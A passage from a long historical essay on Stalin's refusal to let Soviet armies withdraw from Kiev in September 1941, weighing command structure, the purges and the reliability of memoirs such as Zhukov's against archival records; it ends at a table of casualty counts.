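# Stalin's refusal to leave Kiev in 1941 and his later deference to his generals

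## The Soviet high command and the sources on it

In September 1941 Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, refused to let the armies defending Kiev withdraw. German tank columns met behind the city on 16 September, and within about a week the Germans had counted 665,000 prisoners, according to Ziemke and Bauer in *The Blitzkrieg*, a chapter of the US Army's history of the war. In the spring of 1943 Germany massed its armour against another exposed Soviet position, the bulge in the line around Kursk. Two of Stalin's generals, Georgy Zhukov and Aleksandr Vasilevsky, advised him to wait behind deep defences and let the Germans attack first. By the generals' own account he was uneasy about waiting, but he waited, and the attack failed. Many histories say that Stalin learned to trust his generals between the two battles. Whether they are right depends partly on who had the authority to make which decisions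 in the Soviet command, and partly on how reliable the people who described it are, since most of them had served in it.

### Who decided what in summer 1941

Germany invaded on 22 June 1941. The next day the Soviet government created the Stavka, a small supreme headquarters that commanded the armed forces. Its chairman was Marshal Semyon Timoshenko, the defence commissar (minister). Stalin was formally one of its seven members, alongside the foreign commissar Vyacheslav Molotov, the marshals Kliment Voroshilov and Semyon Budyonny, the navy's Nikolai Kuznetsov, and Zhukov, who then headed the General Staff. According to the Presidential Library's *Stavka (General Headquarters) created in USSR*, the same order attached thirteen permanent advisers to it. Six were soldiers and seven were party or government men. The secret police arrested one of the soldiers, Kirill Meretskov, that summer.

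Timoshenko had little power as chairman. Zhukov later remarked that there were two commanders-in-chief, Timoshenko in law and Stalin in fact, since Timoshenko could make no fundamental decision without Stalin. Over the next seven weeks Stalin took the titles that matched his power. On 30 June he became chairman of the State Defence Committee, a war cabinet whose decrees had the force of law for soldiers and civilians. He became chairman of the Stavka on 10 July, defence commissar on 19 July and Supreme Commander-in-Chief on 8 August. He was already head of the government and general secretary of the party, as the preface to the wartime orders in *Russian archive* (2022) notes.

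On paper, the Stavka answered to the State Defence Committee, which dealt mostly with the non-military side of the war. Ziemke and Bauer conclude that in practice neither body had any authority apart from Stalin's. The full Stavka seldom met. Stalin consulted its members one at a time or sent them to a threatened sector as Stavka representatives, senior officers who coordinated one or more commands on the spot. So when a Soviet document of 1941 attributes a decision to the Stavka, Stalin usually made it, after consulting whomever he chose.

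The General Staff did the daily work of gathering reports from the fighting, drafting plans and sending out the Stavka's orders. Marshal Boris Shaposhnikov, a former tsarist officer and the most experienced staff officer in the army, replaced Zhukov as its chief at the end of July 1941. When German bombing began, the Stavka moved from the Kremlin to a mansion near the Kirov Gates, and about a month later to rooms at the Kirovskaya metro station, where Stalin and Shaposhnikov both had offices.

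Moscow commanded the fronts, each a group of several armies under one commander. The Southwestern Front defended Kiev. On 10 July the State Defence Committee placed three theatre commands between Moscow and the fronts, and gave the southwestern one to Budyonny. A military council of the commander, the chief of staff and a political member ran each front. The political member was often a party figure who could contact the leadership directly. Nikita Khrushchev, the party chief in Ukraine, sat on the council of the southwestern theatre.

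At the levels below, party officers called commissars shared command and watched the commander. The system dated from the Civil War that followed the 1917 revolution. The Bolsheviks did not trust the former imperial officers who held some 75 per cent of the Red Army's command posts in 1918, so they gave each unit a commissar who could countermand the commander's orders. The government weakened the system in 1940, restored it in full in July 1941, and abolished it in October 1942.

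A front commander who wanted to retreat therefore had to persuade his own council and then the theatre command, and then wait for Moscow's decision. Stalin could approve a withdrawal, as in a Stavka directive of 5 August 1941, held by the Presidential Library, which told the theatre command and the Southern Front, next to the front at Kiev, how to withdraw their troops. But nobody below Stalin could safely give that approval.

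### What Stalin knew of war, and what his commanders feared

Stalin had never served as a soldier or studied at a military academy. He learned about war as a political overseer in the Civil War. In 1918 the Bolshevik leadership sent him to secure grain in Tsaritsyn, the Volga city that later became Stalingrad. He and Voroshilov took over its defence. Stalin quarrelled with the ex-tsarist officers appointed by Leon Trotsky, the head of the Red Army, and had some of them arrested before Lenin recalled him. In the war against Poland in 1920 he was the political member of the military council of an earlier Southwestern Front. He resisted sending Budyonny's cavalry to the armies advancing on Warsaw, which then lost the battle. Historians still dispute how much the delay mattered. He came out of these years with a habit of overruling specialists and two military friends, Voroshilov and Budyonny.

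Those two were also the only marshals who survived the purge of 1937–38. Stalin's secret police killed the other three and also purged the lower ranks. Zakharov and Sonin (2025), in *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, traced the 1,864 men who held general-grade rank on the eve of the purge. By the end of 1939 the state had executed at least 780 of them, or 41.8 per cent. Another 28 died while awaiting trial, two killed themselves during arrest, up to 161 were sent to the camps, and at least 117 were arrested but not convicted. Together these men made up about 58 per cent of the group. The paper's abstract gives the share arrested as "almost two thirds", which would be true only if the police had also arrested nearly all of the 127 officers whose fate Zakharov and Sonin could not establish.

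Losses were lighter in the lower ranks, though still large. About 24,000 officers of all ranks permanently lost their posts, and nearly 10,000 were arrested. Many of the accusations came from inside the army. Voroshilov, then defence commissar, called on servicemen to report enemies among them, and according to HistoryNet they did so enthusiastically, party members above all. Commanders who survived had learned to be careful with their own subordinates as well as with the police.

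Zakharov and Sonin argue that Stalin was trying to prevent a possible coup rather than responding to a real plot. Former subordinates of the leading victims often escaped, which would be surprising if investigators had been following an actual conspiracy. They also argue that he struck the ablest officers hardest. Their evidence for this is weaker because they infer ability from youth, reasoning that a man who reached a given rank early must have been better at his job. That is a reasonable guess, but a young general in 1936 may also have owed his rank to a patron.

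Executions of senior commanders resumed after the war began. Dmitry Pavlov commanded the Western Front, which the Germans shattered around Białystok and Minsk in the first days. The police arrested him on 4 July. Gateway to Russia's *Why were Red Army commanders shot in the USSR during WWII?* quotes the charges, which included "unauthorized abandonment of strategic locations without permission from the high command". According to Spartacus Educational's *Dmitry Pavlov*, Stalin had the judges leave out the talk of conspiracy, allowed no appeal, and told his staff to inform the fronts so that they would know what awaited defeatists. A firing squad shot Pavlov on 22 July, together with his chief of staff and two other senior officers of the front. Every front commander now had the example of a colleague officially executed for giving up ground without permission.

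Order No. 270 followed on 16 August. Any commander or commissar who tore off his insignia and deserted or surrendered was to be treated as a malicious deserter. His superiors had to shoot him on the spot, and his family faced arrest. Surrounded troops had to keep fighting and demand that their officers do the same. A general in danger of encirclement risked being shot, as Pavlov had been, if he withdrew without permission, and could not lawfully surrender if he stayed and the Germans trapped him.

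The generals' fear of Stalin outlasted 1941. *The Change Of Seasons*, a later chapter of the US Army history, reproduces a story from the memoirs of Konstantin Rokossovsky, a front commander who had spent part of the purge years in prison. While Rokossovsky was in Stalin's office, Stalin called in a general he had just removed. The general said that a Stavka representative had interfered by issuing contradictory instructions and trying to override him. Stalin asked why he had not telephoned. "I didn't dare complain about your representative," the general answered, and Stalin told him that he was being punished for exactly that. Rokossovsky took the exchange as a lesson to new commanders to speak up. One can also read it as a sign of how much information never reached Stalin, since a front commander with a direct line to him had lost his battle rather than complain.

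### Deference, agreement and delegation

A leader defers to an adviser only when he lets the adviser's judgement settle a question on which he himself holds, or leans towards, a different view. If Stalin already wanted to attack at a certain place and Zhukov recommended attacking there, the order that followed shows only that they agreed. If Stalin left the timetable of troop trains to the General Staff because he had no opinion about it, he was delegating. If he and an adviser disagreed and Stalin got his way, he overrode the adviser.

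The distinction matters because most of the evidence fits all of these readings except the last. For example, *The Change Of Seasons* claims that from September 1942 Stalin went into "voluntary, partial military eclipse", and cites the first plan for the counteroffensive at Stalingrad, a map that Zhukov and Vasilevsky signed and Stalin endorsed. He would have endorsed the map whether they had talked him round, he had liked the idea from the start, or he had handed them the whole matter. To identify deference, one has to know what he thought before the advisers spoke, preferably from a record written that day.

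Fear also makes the records harder to interpret. If an adviser guessed what Stalin wanted and recommended it, the record would show no disagreement. Officers who had lived through the 1937 purge and the Pavlov case had reason to do this, so a file with no disagreement in it is weak evidence that nobody disagreed.

### The witnesses and the documents

Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, shaped the later argument over Stalin's war leadership. In *Khrushchev's Secret Speech, 'On the Cult of Personality and Its Consequences'*, Khrushchev (1956) told a closed session of the Twentieth Party Congress, three years after Stalin's death, that Stalin had not directed operations at all for a long time after the invasion, and that he caused serious damage when he did interfere. The passages in Time's *Khrushchev's Denunciation of Stalin* include Khrushchev's best-known charge, that Stalin planned operations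 on a globe. The party did not publish the speech. Siegelbaum explains in *Khrushchev's Secret Speech* that the party sent copies to regional secretaries, and that the US State Department obtained one through Eastern Europe and released it.

Khrushchev had a great deal to hide when he blamed the dead Stalin for such disasters in his 1956 speech, since he had served on the military council that shared responsibility for Kiev in 1941 and the defeat at Kharkov in 1942. His claim that Stalin planned operations on a globe is almost certainly an invention. Zhukov, who no longer had any need to flatter Stalin, denied it in his memoirs. Khrushchev's claim that Stalin was inactive after the German invasion has some truth in it but is greatly exaggerated, as the record of Stalin's visitors shows.

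The generals' memoirs, which began to appear in numbers in the 1960s, are far richer, and nearly every scene of Stalin arguing with his advisers comes from them. State bodies vetted them before publication. Glantz (2001), in *The Soviet-German War 1941-1945*, writes that officials routinely vetted even scholarly books on the war, and that authors avoided whatever the state found embarrassing. Two memoirs may therefore agree partly because the same censors passed both. The generals also had a motive to distort events, since after Stalin's death they could blame him for the defeats and claim credit for the victories.

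Zhukov's book is the most important of them and exists in several versions. Post-Soviet Russian editions, of which the eleventh (1992) is the most widely read, restored passages that the censors had cut, including open criticism of the purge. English readers mostly still have the cut text. In *H-Diplo Review Essay on Georgy Zhukov. Marshal of Victory* (2014), a review of a reissue of the book, the historian Hiroaki Kuromiya checked Zhukov's account of one episode, his victory over the Japanese at Khalkhin Gol in Mongolia in 1939. In every edition, Zhukov writes that Moscow summoned him on 2 June and that his plane landed in Mongolia on 5 June. But Voroshilov had decided to send him on 24 May, and on 30 May Zhukov was already reporting to Moscow from the theatre. He never mentions Mikhail Bogdanov, the chief of staff who drew up the decisive offensive, and says nothing about Grigory Shtern,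 his superior there, whom the police shot in October 1941. Zhukov had privileged access to the archives while he was writing, so Kuromiya doubts that the dates are a mistake.

The evidence on dates is solid, but Kuromiya acknowledges that he offers mainly suspicion about Zhukov's motives. A false date for an event in 1939 does not make Zhukov's account of a conversation in July 1941 false. The evidence does establish that he moved dates and dropped colleagues when it suited him. Restoring the censored passages does not correct these changes, because Zhukov made them himself. He was also biased both for and against Stalin. He called Stalin an absolute dictator, but he stayed grateful that Stalin had never said a bad word about him during the purge, and he blamed Stalin's subordinates for his own post-war fall.

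Since the 1990s, Russian archivists have published the Stavka's directives, the defence commissar's orders, some with Stalin's corrections in the margins, and transcripts of his teleprinter conversations with front commanders. Unlike the memoirs, these were not rewritten afterwards to protect a reputation. However, a directive records the outcome of an argument but not the argument itself, and a joint signature by Stalin and Vasilevsky does not show which of them had persuaded the other. The teleprinter transcripts are better evidence of this because they preserve question and answer, although a commander who knew that Moscow would file his words chose them accordingly. The published documents are also a selection, and Kuromiya complains that access to military records remains very tightly controlled, so a missing document proves little.

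The last source is the log of visitors to Stalin's Kremlin office, in which his duty secretaries wrote down who came and when they entered and left. It is the best check there is on Khrushchev's story. It lists visitors every day for the first week of the war and none on 29 and 30 June. This fits the recollection of Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. *Stalin tries to cope*, which follows Mikoyan, reports that the leadership had to go out to Stalin and ask him to head the new State Defence Committee, and that he was back at work in the Kremlin on 1 July. The "long time" that Khrushchev described was therefore about two days.

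However, the secretaries logged only one office and did not write down what anyone said. Stalin also worked by telephone, at his dacha outside Moscow and, from the summer of 1941, in rooms near the Kirov Gates. If a general claims to have argued with him in July or August of that year but is not in the log for that day, he may have invented the meeting or met Stalin somewhere else.

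## Stalin's refusals to withdraw from Kiev, July to September 1941

By the end of August 1941 the Southwestern Front held a triangle of Ukraine with Kiev at its western tip. The northern side followed the river Desna, and the southern side followed the Dnieper, which flows south-east from the city past Cherkassy and Kremenchug. General Mikhail Kirponos, the front's commander, had six armies with more than fifty divisions, but he had to spread them along some 800 kilometres. His strongest formations stood around Kiev, facing the German Sixth Army. The two long sides were much more weakly defended, and all food and ammunition for the men at Kiev came through the open eastern end of the triangle.

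The Germans had tanks within reach of both corners of that open end. Heinz Guderian's Panzer Group 2 belonged to Army Group Centre, which had spent the summer driving towards Moscow. It could turn south, cross the Desna and come down behind Kirponos. Ewald von Kleist's Panzer Group 1, part of Army Group South, could cross the Dnieper near Kremenchug and come up to meet it, about 200 kilometres east of Kiev. Most of Kirponos's men would have had to walk that distance to get out, so they needed the order to withdraw while encirclement was still only a prediction. Much of the argument that summer was about what the Germans would do next.

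### Retreats refused and retreats too late, June and July

Zhukov helped to get a retreat cancelled in the first dispute over withdrawal in Ukraine, a month before the day on which he says he told Stalin to give up Kiev. In late June the front fought a huge tank battle around Lutsk, Rovno and Brody. According to Рамазанов and Ігнатова, in *Київська стратегічна оборонна операція*, an article on the Kiev defensive operation, Kirponos judged the counter-attacks a failure and decided to stop them. He wanted three rifle corps to hold the old frontier line while the tank units recovered behind it. Zhukov, who was there as the Stavka's representative, disagreed and reported to Stalin, who ordered the attacks to continue from the morning of 27 June. Рамазанов and Ігнатова call the consequences fatal. They put the front's losses in the counter-attacks at 2,648 tanks and describe wide gaps opening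 between its armies. The tank figure seems to cover all the counter-attacks, so some of those losses came before Stalin stepped in.

On 30 June the Stavka let Kirponos fall back to the old fortifications. German tanks broke through them on 7 July and within days reached the Irpen, a small river some 15 kilometres west of Kiev. On 11 July, a week after Pavlov's arrest, Stalin telegraphed Khrushchev to say he had reliable information that the whole leadership of the front had panicked and meant to take the troops back across the Dnieper. He threatened to punish them all severely as cowards and deserters if they took a single step in that direction. Russian archivists have published the telegram, so we do not rely on anyone's memory for this threat.

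Kiev held, though probably not because of Stalin's threat. On 10 July Franz Halder, the chief of the German army staff, had forbidden Army Group South to send its tanks against the city, because Hitler wanted to trap the Soviet armies west of the Dnieper first. Stalin could not have known this. From Moscow, it looked as if his warning had prevented an imminent retreat.

Hitler was targeting the 6th and 12th Armies, south-west of Kiev. The Stavka ordered them to retreat only when Kleist's tanks were already moving round behind them, and by 21 July the Germans held the line where the two armies were supposed to stop. On 24 July Kirponos, who could no longer control them properly, asked the Stavka to transfer both armies to the neighbouring Southern Front, and it agreed. The change disrupted their supplies further. On 1 August the two army commanders, Pavel Ponedelin and Ivan Muzychenko, reported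 that the Germans had surrounded them near Uman, that they had no shells and that their fuel was running out. The battle was over six days later, and German records put the Soviet loss at 103,000 men. In September Stalin cited this disaster as an argument against retreating from Kiev, though it could equally have supported retreating in good time.

### The dispute over 29 July

According to his published memoirs, Zhukov went to see Stalin on 29 July, during the battle of Uman, to warn him about Kiev. He said Army Group Centre had lost heavily at Smolensk and had no reserves, so it would not resume its attack on Moscow soon. He identified the weak point as the Central Front around Gomel, north of Kiev, whose two armies were badly worn down. If the Germans broke through there, they could reach the rear of the Southwestern Front.

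Zhukov proposed giving the Central Front three more armies, one of them from the reserve. Stalin objected that this would weaken Moscow. Zhukov offered to bring nine divisions from the Far East, but Stalin thought this would leave the country open to Japan. Zhukov then said that the Southwestern Front should withdraw behind the Dnieper. Stalin asked what would become of Kiev, and Zhukov answered that the Soviets would have to give it up. Stalin called this nonsense. Zhukov replied that if Stalin thought his chief of staff talked nonsense, he should dismiss him and send him to the front, and Stalin did. Chrisman, who recounts the campaign largely from Guderian's side, repeats the scene as fact and adds that Stalin took the advice as a sign that Zhukov had lost his nerve.

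Zhukov did leave the General Staff at the end of July, and on 30 July the Stavka gave him command of a new Reserve Front west of Moscow. The quarrel over Kiev, however, is not on record. The historian Geoffrey Roberts studied Zhukov's personal papers and uncensored memoirs for a biography. According to the HistoryNet review *Stalin's General*, he found no contemporary evidence that Zhukov spoke his mind to Stalin that summer, and concluded that Zhukov followed orders and organised counter-offensives, most of which went badly.

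Zhukov also left a second version of his departure from the General Staff. In *An Autobiographical Pact*, Roberts (2014) describes a draft among Zhukov's papers in the Russian State Military Archive in which Zhukov asked to leave for a field command. He got the reserve armies, with which he then won a local victory at Yelnya, east of Smolensk. Roberts gives a motive for the published story that Zhukov was dismissed for giving the right advice. While Khrushchev ruled, writers had blamed Zhukov for the loss of Kiev and other defeats, and the story would clear him. Roberts thinks we may never know which version is true.

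In both versions Zhukov asks to go, but they differ over whether Kiev was the reason. Some of the surrounding facts favour the draft's quieter version. Zhukov much preferred field command to staff work, and in his unpublished papers he admitted that he had been unprepared to head the General Staff. His new post gave him about fifty divisions and orders for a major counter-offensive in the Smolensk region. Stalin had approved Pavlov's execution only a week earlier, and it would have been odd for him to trust such an attack to a general who he thought had lost his nerve. However, Zhukov produced both the draft and the book long afterwards, and no second witness supports either account. The Kremlin visitors' log does not record what anyone said.

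The accuracy of Zhukov's forecast is a reason for caution. Hitler put Army Group Centre on the defensive on 30 July, the day after the supposed conversation, and Guderian's tanks later came through the sector that Zhukov says he named. Zhukov may have foreseen this, but he was writing in the 1960s, when the outcome was well known. Roberts suggests that his Soviet editors, themselves historians, may have cut some of his other disputes with Stalin because they thought his claims to foresight owed something to hindsight. Kuromiya's work on the Mongolian campaign adds to the doubt, since Zhukov had altered dates there as well. Zhukov may have raised Kiev with Stalin in late July, but his own account is the only source for this most famous example of Stalin overriding a general, and he had been blamed for the defeat.

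### Warnings and assurances in August

Stalin was hearing from Kiev that the city would hold. The German Sixth Army reached its outskirts on 6 August. Two days later, over the direct teleprinter line to the front's headquarters, Stalin asked Kirponos whether it was true that the front had light-heartedly decided to surrender Kiev for lack of troops. Kirponos replied that Stalin had been misinformed, and that he and his council were doing everything to keep the city. After the telegram of 11 July, he could not safely have answered otherwise. But the defence did hold. A new army, the 37th under Andrei Vlasov, stopped the Germans and from 12 August pushed them back in places, and Hitler called off the assault. Stalin could now point to a real success when anyone said that Kiev was indefensible, though it had been won against infantry coming from the west.

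On 19 August Zhukov, now at the Reserve Front, sent Stalin a warning whose text survives. Chrisman writes that Zhukov was alarmed by prisoners' reports that Army Group Centre had gone over to the defensive on the road to Moscow. He concluded that the Germans meant to deal with the Soviet armies to the south first. In the text printed in his memoirs, he predicted a thrust through Chernigov, Konotop and Priluki into the rear of the Southwestern Front. He asked for a large force, with at least a thousand tanks, to gather near Konotop and strike the Germans in the flank as they came south, but did not suggest giving up Kiev.

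Stalin and Shaposhnikov replied that they thought Zhukov's forecast was correct. They wrote that they had created the new Bryansk Front under General Andrei Yeryomenko to prevent such an advance, and that they were taking other measures. Chrisman adds that Stalin repeated his determination to hold Kiev. Stalin disagreed with Zhukov about what it would take to stop Guderian, or perhaps about what the country could spare.

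The Stavka had independently made much the same forecast. Its Directive No. 001084, issued the same day, listed the probable German moves, starting with an advance around Kiev from north and south into the area of Chernigov, Konotop, Piryatin and Cherkassy. Рамазанов and Ігнатова think it expected the pincers to swing less widely than they did. The Stavka ordered the Southwestern Front to defend the Dnieper, hold Kiev at any cost, cover the approaches to Chernigov, Konotop and Kharkov, and take at least eight rifle divisions into reserve. That reserve would have been the natural force to use against Guderian. But on 4 September Budyonny was still asking for permission to pull four divisions out of the line to form a reserve, so the eight divisions had evidently not been set aside.

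On the same day, Moscow agreed to bring back the 5th Army, which was fighting far to the west of the Dnieper on the edge of the Pripet marshes. Budyonny and Kirponos had asked for this several times. Рамазанов and Ігнатова quote the front's order of 19 August, which gave the threat to the flank from Gomel as the reason. The army was to move by night and be in position on a new line along the Dnieper and the Desna by the morning of 25 August. Stalin was willing to give up ground west of the Dnieper if he could keep Kiev and its bridgehead on the western bank. In effect he had granted most of what Zhukov says he asked for on 29 July, except the withdrawal from Kiev.

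The army's retreat went badly. It had to cross two large rivers, the Pripet and the Dnieper, by two crossings and a railway bridge. It covered its departure with artillery fire to deceive the Germans, but the German high command had told its Sixth Army on 18 August to be ready to pursue. Kirponos's staff planned to bend the retreating army's right wing back towards Chernigov, but cancelled the move on 20 August. They soon found that this was a mistake, because German troops were advancing on Chernigov from the north. On 23 August a German advance party seized the Dnieper bridge at Okuninovo, north of Kiev. Soviet aircraft burned the bridge behind the party, but it held on until German engineers repaired the bridge at the start of September. Vlasov's 37th Army had to send a rifle corps against the bridgehead, but the corps failed to clear it.

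Meanwhile, the Germans settled their own argument over whether to advance on Moscow. On 21 August Hitler ordered Army Group Centre to send enough forces south to destroy the Soviet 5th Army before it could retreat behind the Desna. On the night of 23 August Guderian tried in person to persuade him to return to the Moscow plan, but failed, and set out for Ukraine two days later. Zhukov's telegram predicting the move south had therefore reached Stalin before Hitler ordered it.

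Stalin placed his hopes in Yeryomenko. In a direct-line talk on 24 August he offered him more aircraft and rocket launchers if he would promise to smash "the scoundrel Guderian", and Yeryomenko answered that he certainly would. On the same day, according to Chrisman, Shaposhnikov told Yeryomenko to expect Guderian's main blow on his northern wing, towards Bryansk and then Moscow. The blow fell on his southern wing the next day. Because of the mistaken forecast, a strong army, the 50th, had moved to the quiet northern sector. On 26 August Guderian's leading division captured a long wooden bridge over the Desna at Novgorod-Seversky before Soviet engineers could blow it up. Stalin had agreed on paper with Zhukov about where the Germans would go, yet five days later Shaposhnikov, his chief of staff, was preparing for an attack on Moscow.

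Yeryomenko attacked on 2 September under pressure from the Stavka, before his troops were ready. His two striking groups advanced about 140 kilometres apart. Soviet aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties against Guderian in about a week. The Germans lost time and had to keep a corps guarding their eastern flank, but their spearhead continued south, and by 6 September Yeryomenko's own mobile troops were fighting to escape encirclement. Chrisman attributes the failure partly to the Bryansk Front's orders, which still required it to guard the way to Moscow, so it worked harder at keeping Guderian from turning east than at stopping his move south.

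### The requests of 4 to 11 September

On 4 September Budyonny reported to Stalin that both his flanks were in danger. He asked for reinforcements or, if there were none, for permission to take four divisions from the 37th and 26th Armies around and below Kiev. Shaposhnikov refused both requests on Stalin's instructions. Two days later the Stavka transferred the 21st Army, which was cut off from Yeryomenko, to Kirponos. Kirponos ordered it to attack Guderian's rear, but this had little effect. On 7 September Guderian's tanks crossed the Seim, the last sizeable river before Konotop.

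On the same day Kirponos asked Budyonny for permission to bring the 5th Army and the right wing of the 37th back behind the Desna, and the front's council sent the same request to the Stavka. Chernigov fell on 8 September. Shaposhnikov replied on 9 September that the troops could cross the Desna, but that the front must keep its bridgehead at Kiev and a stretch of line north of the city. The permission came too late to help much. Рамазанов and Ігнатова count about 4,000 riflemen left in the 5th Army by the evening of 10 September, fewer than a single division should have had.

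That day Guderian's 3rd Panzer Division took Romny, about 200 kilometres east of Kiev. Far to the south, the Germans were massing in the Kremenchug bridgehead. Budyonny and the front command now agreed that only a general retreat would save the armies. On 11 September Budyonny asked the Stavka to let the front leave Kiev and withdraw to the river Psel, some 250 kilometres to the east. He wrote that only strong reserves could prevent an encirclement, that he had none, and that delay would mean losing the troops and much equipment. Khrushchev, the political member of his council, also signed the telegram.

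That evening Stalin spoke to Kirponos over the direct line and called the proposal dangerous. He said that if the troops left the Dnieper, the Germans would at once occupy its eastern bank, and Kirponos would have to fight off attacks from the west as well as from Konotop and Kremenchug. He warned, "If the enemy's Konotop group joins the Kremenchug group, you will be surrounded." This is what happened, so he had not missed the danger. He reminded Kirponos that earlier retreats to unprepared lines had ended in disaster. Stalin ordered him first to take troops from wherever he could, even from the Kiev fortifications, and attack the Germans at Konotop together with Yeryomenko, and then to prepare a line on the Psel. Only after that could Kirponos leave Kiev, and he was not to leave it or blow up the bridges without the Stavka's permission.

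In the published transcript, Kirponos answered that his command had not thought of withdrawing until Moscow asked for its views. It had only asked for reserves, because the front had stretched to more than 800 kilometres. Stalin rejected this, quoting Budyonny's telegram of that day to show that both the marshal and the front's command had favoured an immediate withdrawal. He told Kirponos to stop looking for lines of retreat and look for ways to resist. Kirponos said that the instructions were clear. Nobody on the line had argued for the retreat that the commanders on the spot thought necessary. Stalin had one written argument for it, Budyonny's telegram, and Kirponos had just distanced himself from it.

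Budyonny lost his command to Timoshenko that same evening. Рамазанов and Ігнатова place the change on 12 September and Енциклопедія Сучасної України's *Київська оборонна операція* (2012) on 13 September, but these dates probably mark Timoshenko's arrival in Ukraine. Zhukov places the decision earlier. He writes in his memoirs that he arrived in Moscow on 9 September, discussed the coming loss of Kiev with Stalin in Stalin's private apartment, and suggested Timoshenko as the new commander, and that Stalin then telephoned Shaposhnikov and told him to summon Timoshenko. According to the official record, as set out in an unsigned article on the site Weapons and Warfare, Zhukov met Stalin in the office on 11 September, for about four hours from 5:10 p.m., and Shaposhnikov and Timoshenko were also there. At 7:10 p.m. the Stavka sent out the order giving Zhukov the Leningrad Front, and a few minutes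 later the order appointing Timoshenko.

The record confirms that Zhukov was with Stalin on the evening when the fate of Kiev was being discussed, but also that his account gives the wrong day, room and company. He may well have spoken about Kiev, but his account does not establish what he said. The timing also suggests that Stalin was doing more than punishing Budyonny for one telegram. In the same few minutes, Stalin removed Voroshilov, his other old friend from the Civil War, from Leningrad, and he replaced both men with professional soldiers.

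### The ring closes, 12 to 16 September

Kleist's tanks broke out of the Kremenchug bridgehead on 12 September and reached Khorol by evening, overrunning the headquarters of the 38th Army on the way. On the same day the Stavka promoted Yeryomenko to colonel general and ordered him to prepare a new attack on Guderian's flank by 18 September. His tank brigades had about twenty working tanks in total. Рамазанов and Ігнатова write that Stalin had refused the retreat partly because Yeryomenko had assured him that he would destroy Guderian's group. If so, Stalin was still relying on Yeryomenko's August promise after the attack based on it had failed.

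On 13 September Timoshenko told Stalin that he would hold Kiev. He expected reinforcements and had hopes of Yeryomenko's attack. It was also his first report since Stalin had removed his predecessor, a marshal who wanted to retreat. He received only one rifle division and two tank brigades with a hundred tanks. The Germans reached Lubny that day, and the gap between the two panzer groups shrank to about 40 kilometres.

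During the night of 13–14 September Major General Vasily Tupikov, Kirponos's chief of staff, sent Moscow and Timoshenko an army-by-army account of the front. He reported that the 21st Army's defence had broken down for good, the 5th could not steady its line, and the Germans had broken through at the boundary of the 37th. The rear services of the retreating armies were becoming mixed up. He closed by writing that the start of "the catastrophe you understand" was a matter of days, but he made no request and left Shaposhnikov to draw the conclusion. Рамазанов and Ігнатова add that almost the same text soon followed over the signatures of the whole council of the front.

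Shaposhnikov called Tupikov's report panicky. He told the front to keep calm, ordered the 21st and 5th Armies to stop retreating, and demanded that everyone fight without looking back and carry out Stalin's instructions of 11 September. He had been receiving such requests for ten days, and Stalin had decided the question in his presence. He may not have believed his own reply. Vasilevsky, his deputy, later wrote that the two of them had tried more than once to persuade Stalin to withdraw the troops. If that is right, Shaposhnikov shared at least some of Tupikov's fears, but Vasilevsky had his own reasons to remember himself as having favoured withdrawal.

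At about six in the evening on 14 September, a small German detachment from the north met an engineer company from the south near Lubny. Guderian's men already held Lokhvitsa with three tanks and a few guns. For the next two days the ring had wide gaps that a determined force could have used to escape. On 15 September the front's command again asked permission to leave the Kiev fortifications, reporting that the Germans were cutting the city off from the east and that the front had no reserves. That afternoon Timoshenko, who had been in his post for four days at most, told Shaposhnikov that he now wanted the whole front to withdraw at once. On 16 September the 3rd and 16th Panzer Divisions linked up firmly south of Lokhvitsa, encircling most of Kirponos's front.

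### An oral order and a written one, 16 to 20 September

On 16 September Ivan Bagramyan, the head of operations on Kirponos's staff, was at Timoshenko's headquarters in Poltava. According to Bagramyan's memoirs, Timoshenko said that they must act while the ring was still loose, and that the Supreme Command would surely come to the same decision in the end. Bagramyan thought that the marshal did not quite believe this. Timoshenko told him to fly to Kirponos's headquarters in Piryatin and order him orally to abandon the Kiev fortifications, leave covering troops on the Dnieper, begin withdrawing the main forces to the Psel, and strike at Lubny and Romny to slow the German tanks. Timoshenko would not put the order in writing, explaining that the flight was dangerous and that such a document must not fall into German hands. A written order would also have proved that he had gone against Stalin.

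Bagramyan is the only source for the conversation at Poltava, but the order has better support, since Kirponos asked Moscow about it. Kirponos would not act without something in writing, because Stalin had told him personally on 11 September not to leave Kiev without the Stavka's permission, and he knew what had happened to Pavlov. Bagramyan protested in vain. Kirponos had no contact with Timoshenko's staff, so he had Tupikov draft a radio message asking the Stavka to confirm Timoshenko's decision. Рамазанов and Ігнатова say it was sent at five in the morning on 17 September.

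Kirponos had asked about withdrawing the front to the Psel, and the answer took most of a day. In Vasilevsky's account, he and Shaposhnikov went back to Stalin on 17 September and had a difficult conversation with him. Stalin accused the commanders of resisting weakly and agreed only to let the 5th and 37th Armies pull back to better positions. During the night of 17–18 September, Shaposhnikov told Kirponos that the Stavka allowed the 37th Army to leave Kiev, but did not mention a withdrawal of the front.

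Kirponos had spent a day asking for permission to withdraw, the last day on which his staff could still reach everyone. On the evening of 17 September, before the message came and before he lost touch with his armies altogether, he ordered them to break out to the east. The 21st Army was to attack towards Romny and the 26th towards Lubny, while the 37th was to leave Kiev and follow the 5th. Outside the ring, the 38th and 40th Armies were to attack inwards to meet them.

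The breakout never became a single operation. On 18 September, Soviet troops attacking from the east came within about a kilometre of Romny, where Guderian had his headquarters. He later moved it to Konotop. Inside the ring, men attacked in crowds with hardly any artillery, and in places they got through. German infantry entered Kiev on 19 September, and the Germans split the pocket into three the same day. The remains of the 26th Army held out the longest, until 26 September. Its commander, Fyodor Kostenko, fought his way out with a large group, and Bagramyan also escaped.

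Kirponos marched with the remnants of the 5th Army and the front's staff, about 2,000 people in the end. On 20 September the 3rd Panzer Division caught the column near the village of Dryukovshchina, 15 kilometres from Lokhvitsa, and drove it into a wood. Kirponos was hit in the left leg while directing the defence near the firing line. His men carried him deeper into the trees, where a mortar shell landed beside him and killed him. Tupikov, whose report Shaposhnikov had called panicky six days before, died trying to break out of the same encirclement.

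## Why Stalin refused, and what the refusal cost

When organised resistance ended on 26 September, the Red Army had lost the 5th, 21st, 26th and 37th Armies and large parts of two more. Kirponos, his chief of staff and two members of his council were dead. Published counts of the men lost range from 222,000 to more than 700,000, mainly because they cover different places and dates.

### The counts

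| Figure | What it counts | Area and dates |
|---|---|---|
| 452,720 | Soviet troops inside the ring, from the front's own data | The pocket east of Kiev, mid-September |
| 616,304 | Soviet killed, captured and missing | The whole Kiev operation, 7 July to 26 September |
| 700,544 | The same, plus 84,240 wounded and sick | The whole Kiev operation, 7 July to 26 September |
| 665,212 | Prisoners claimed by the Germans | The pocket, two Dnieper bridgeheads and the Gomel area, 20 August to 26 September |

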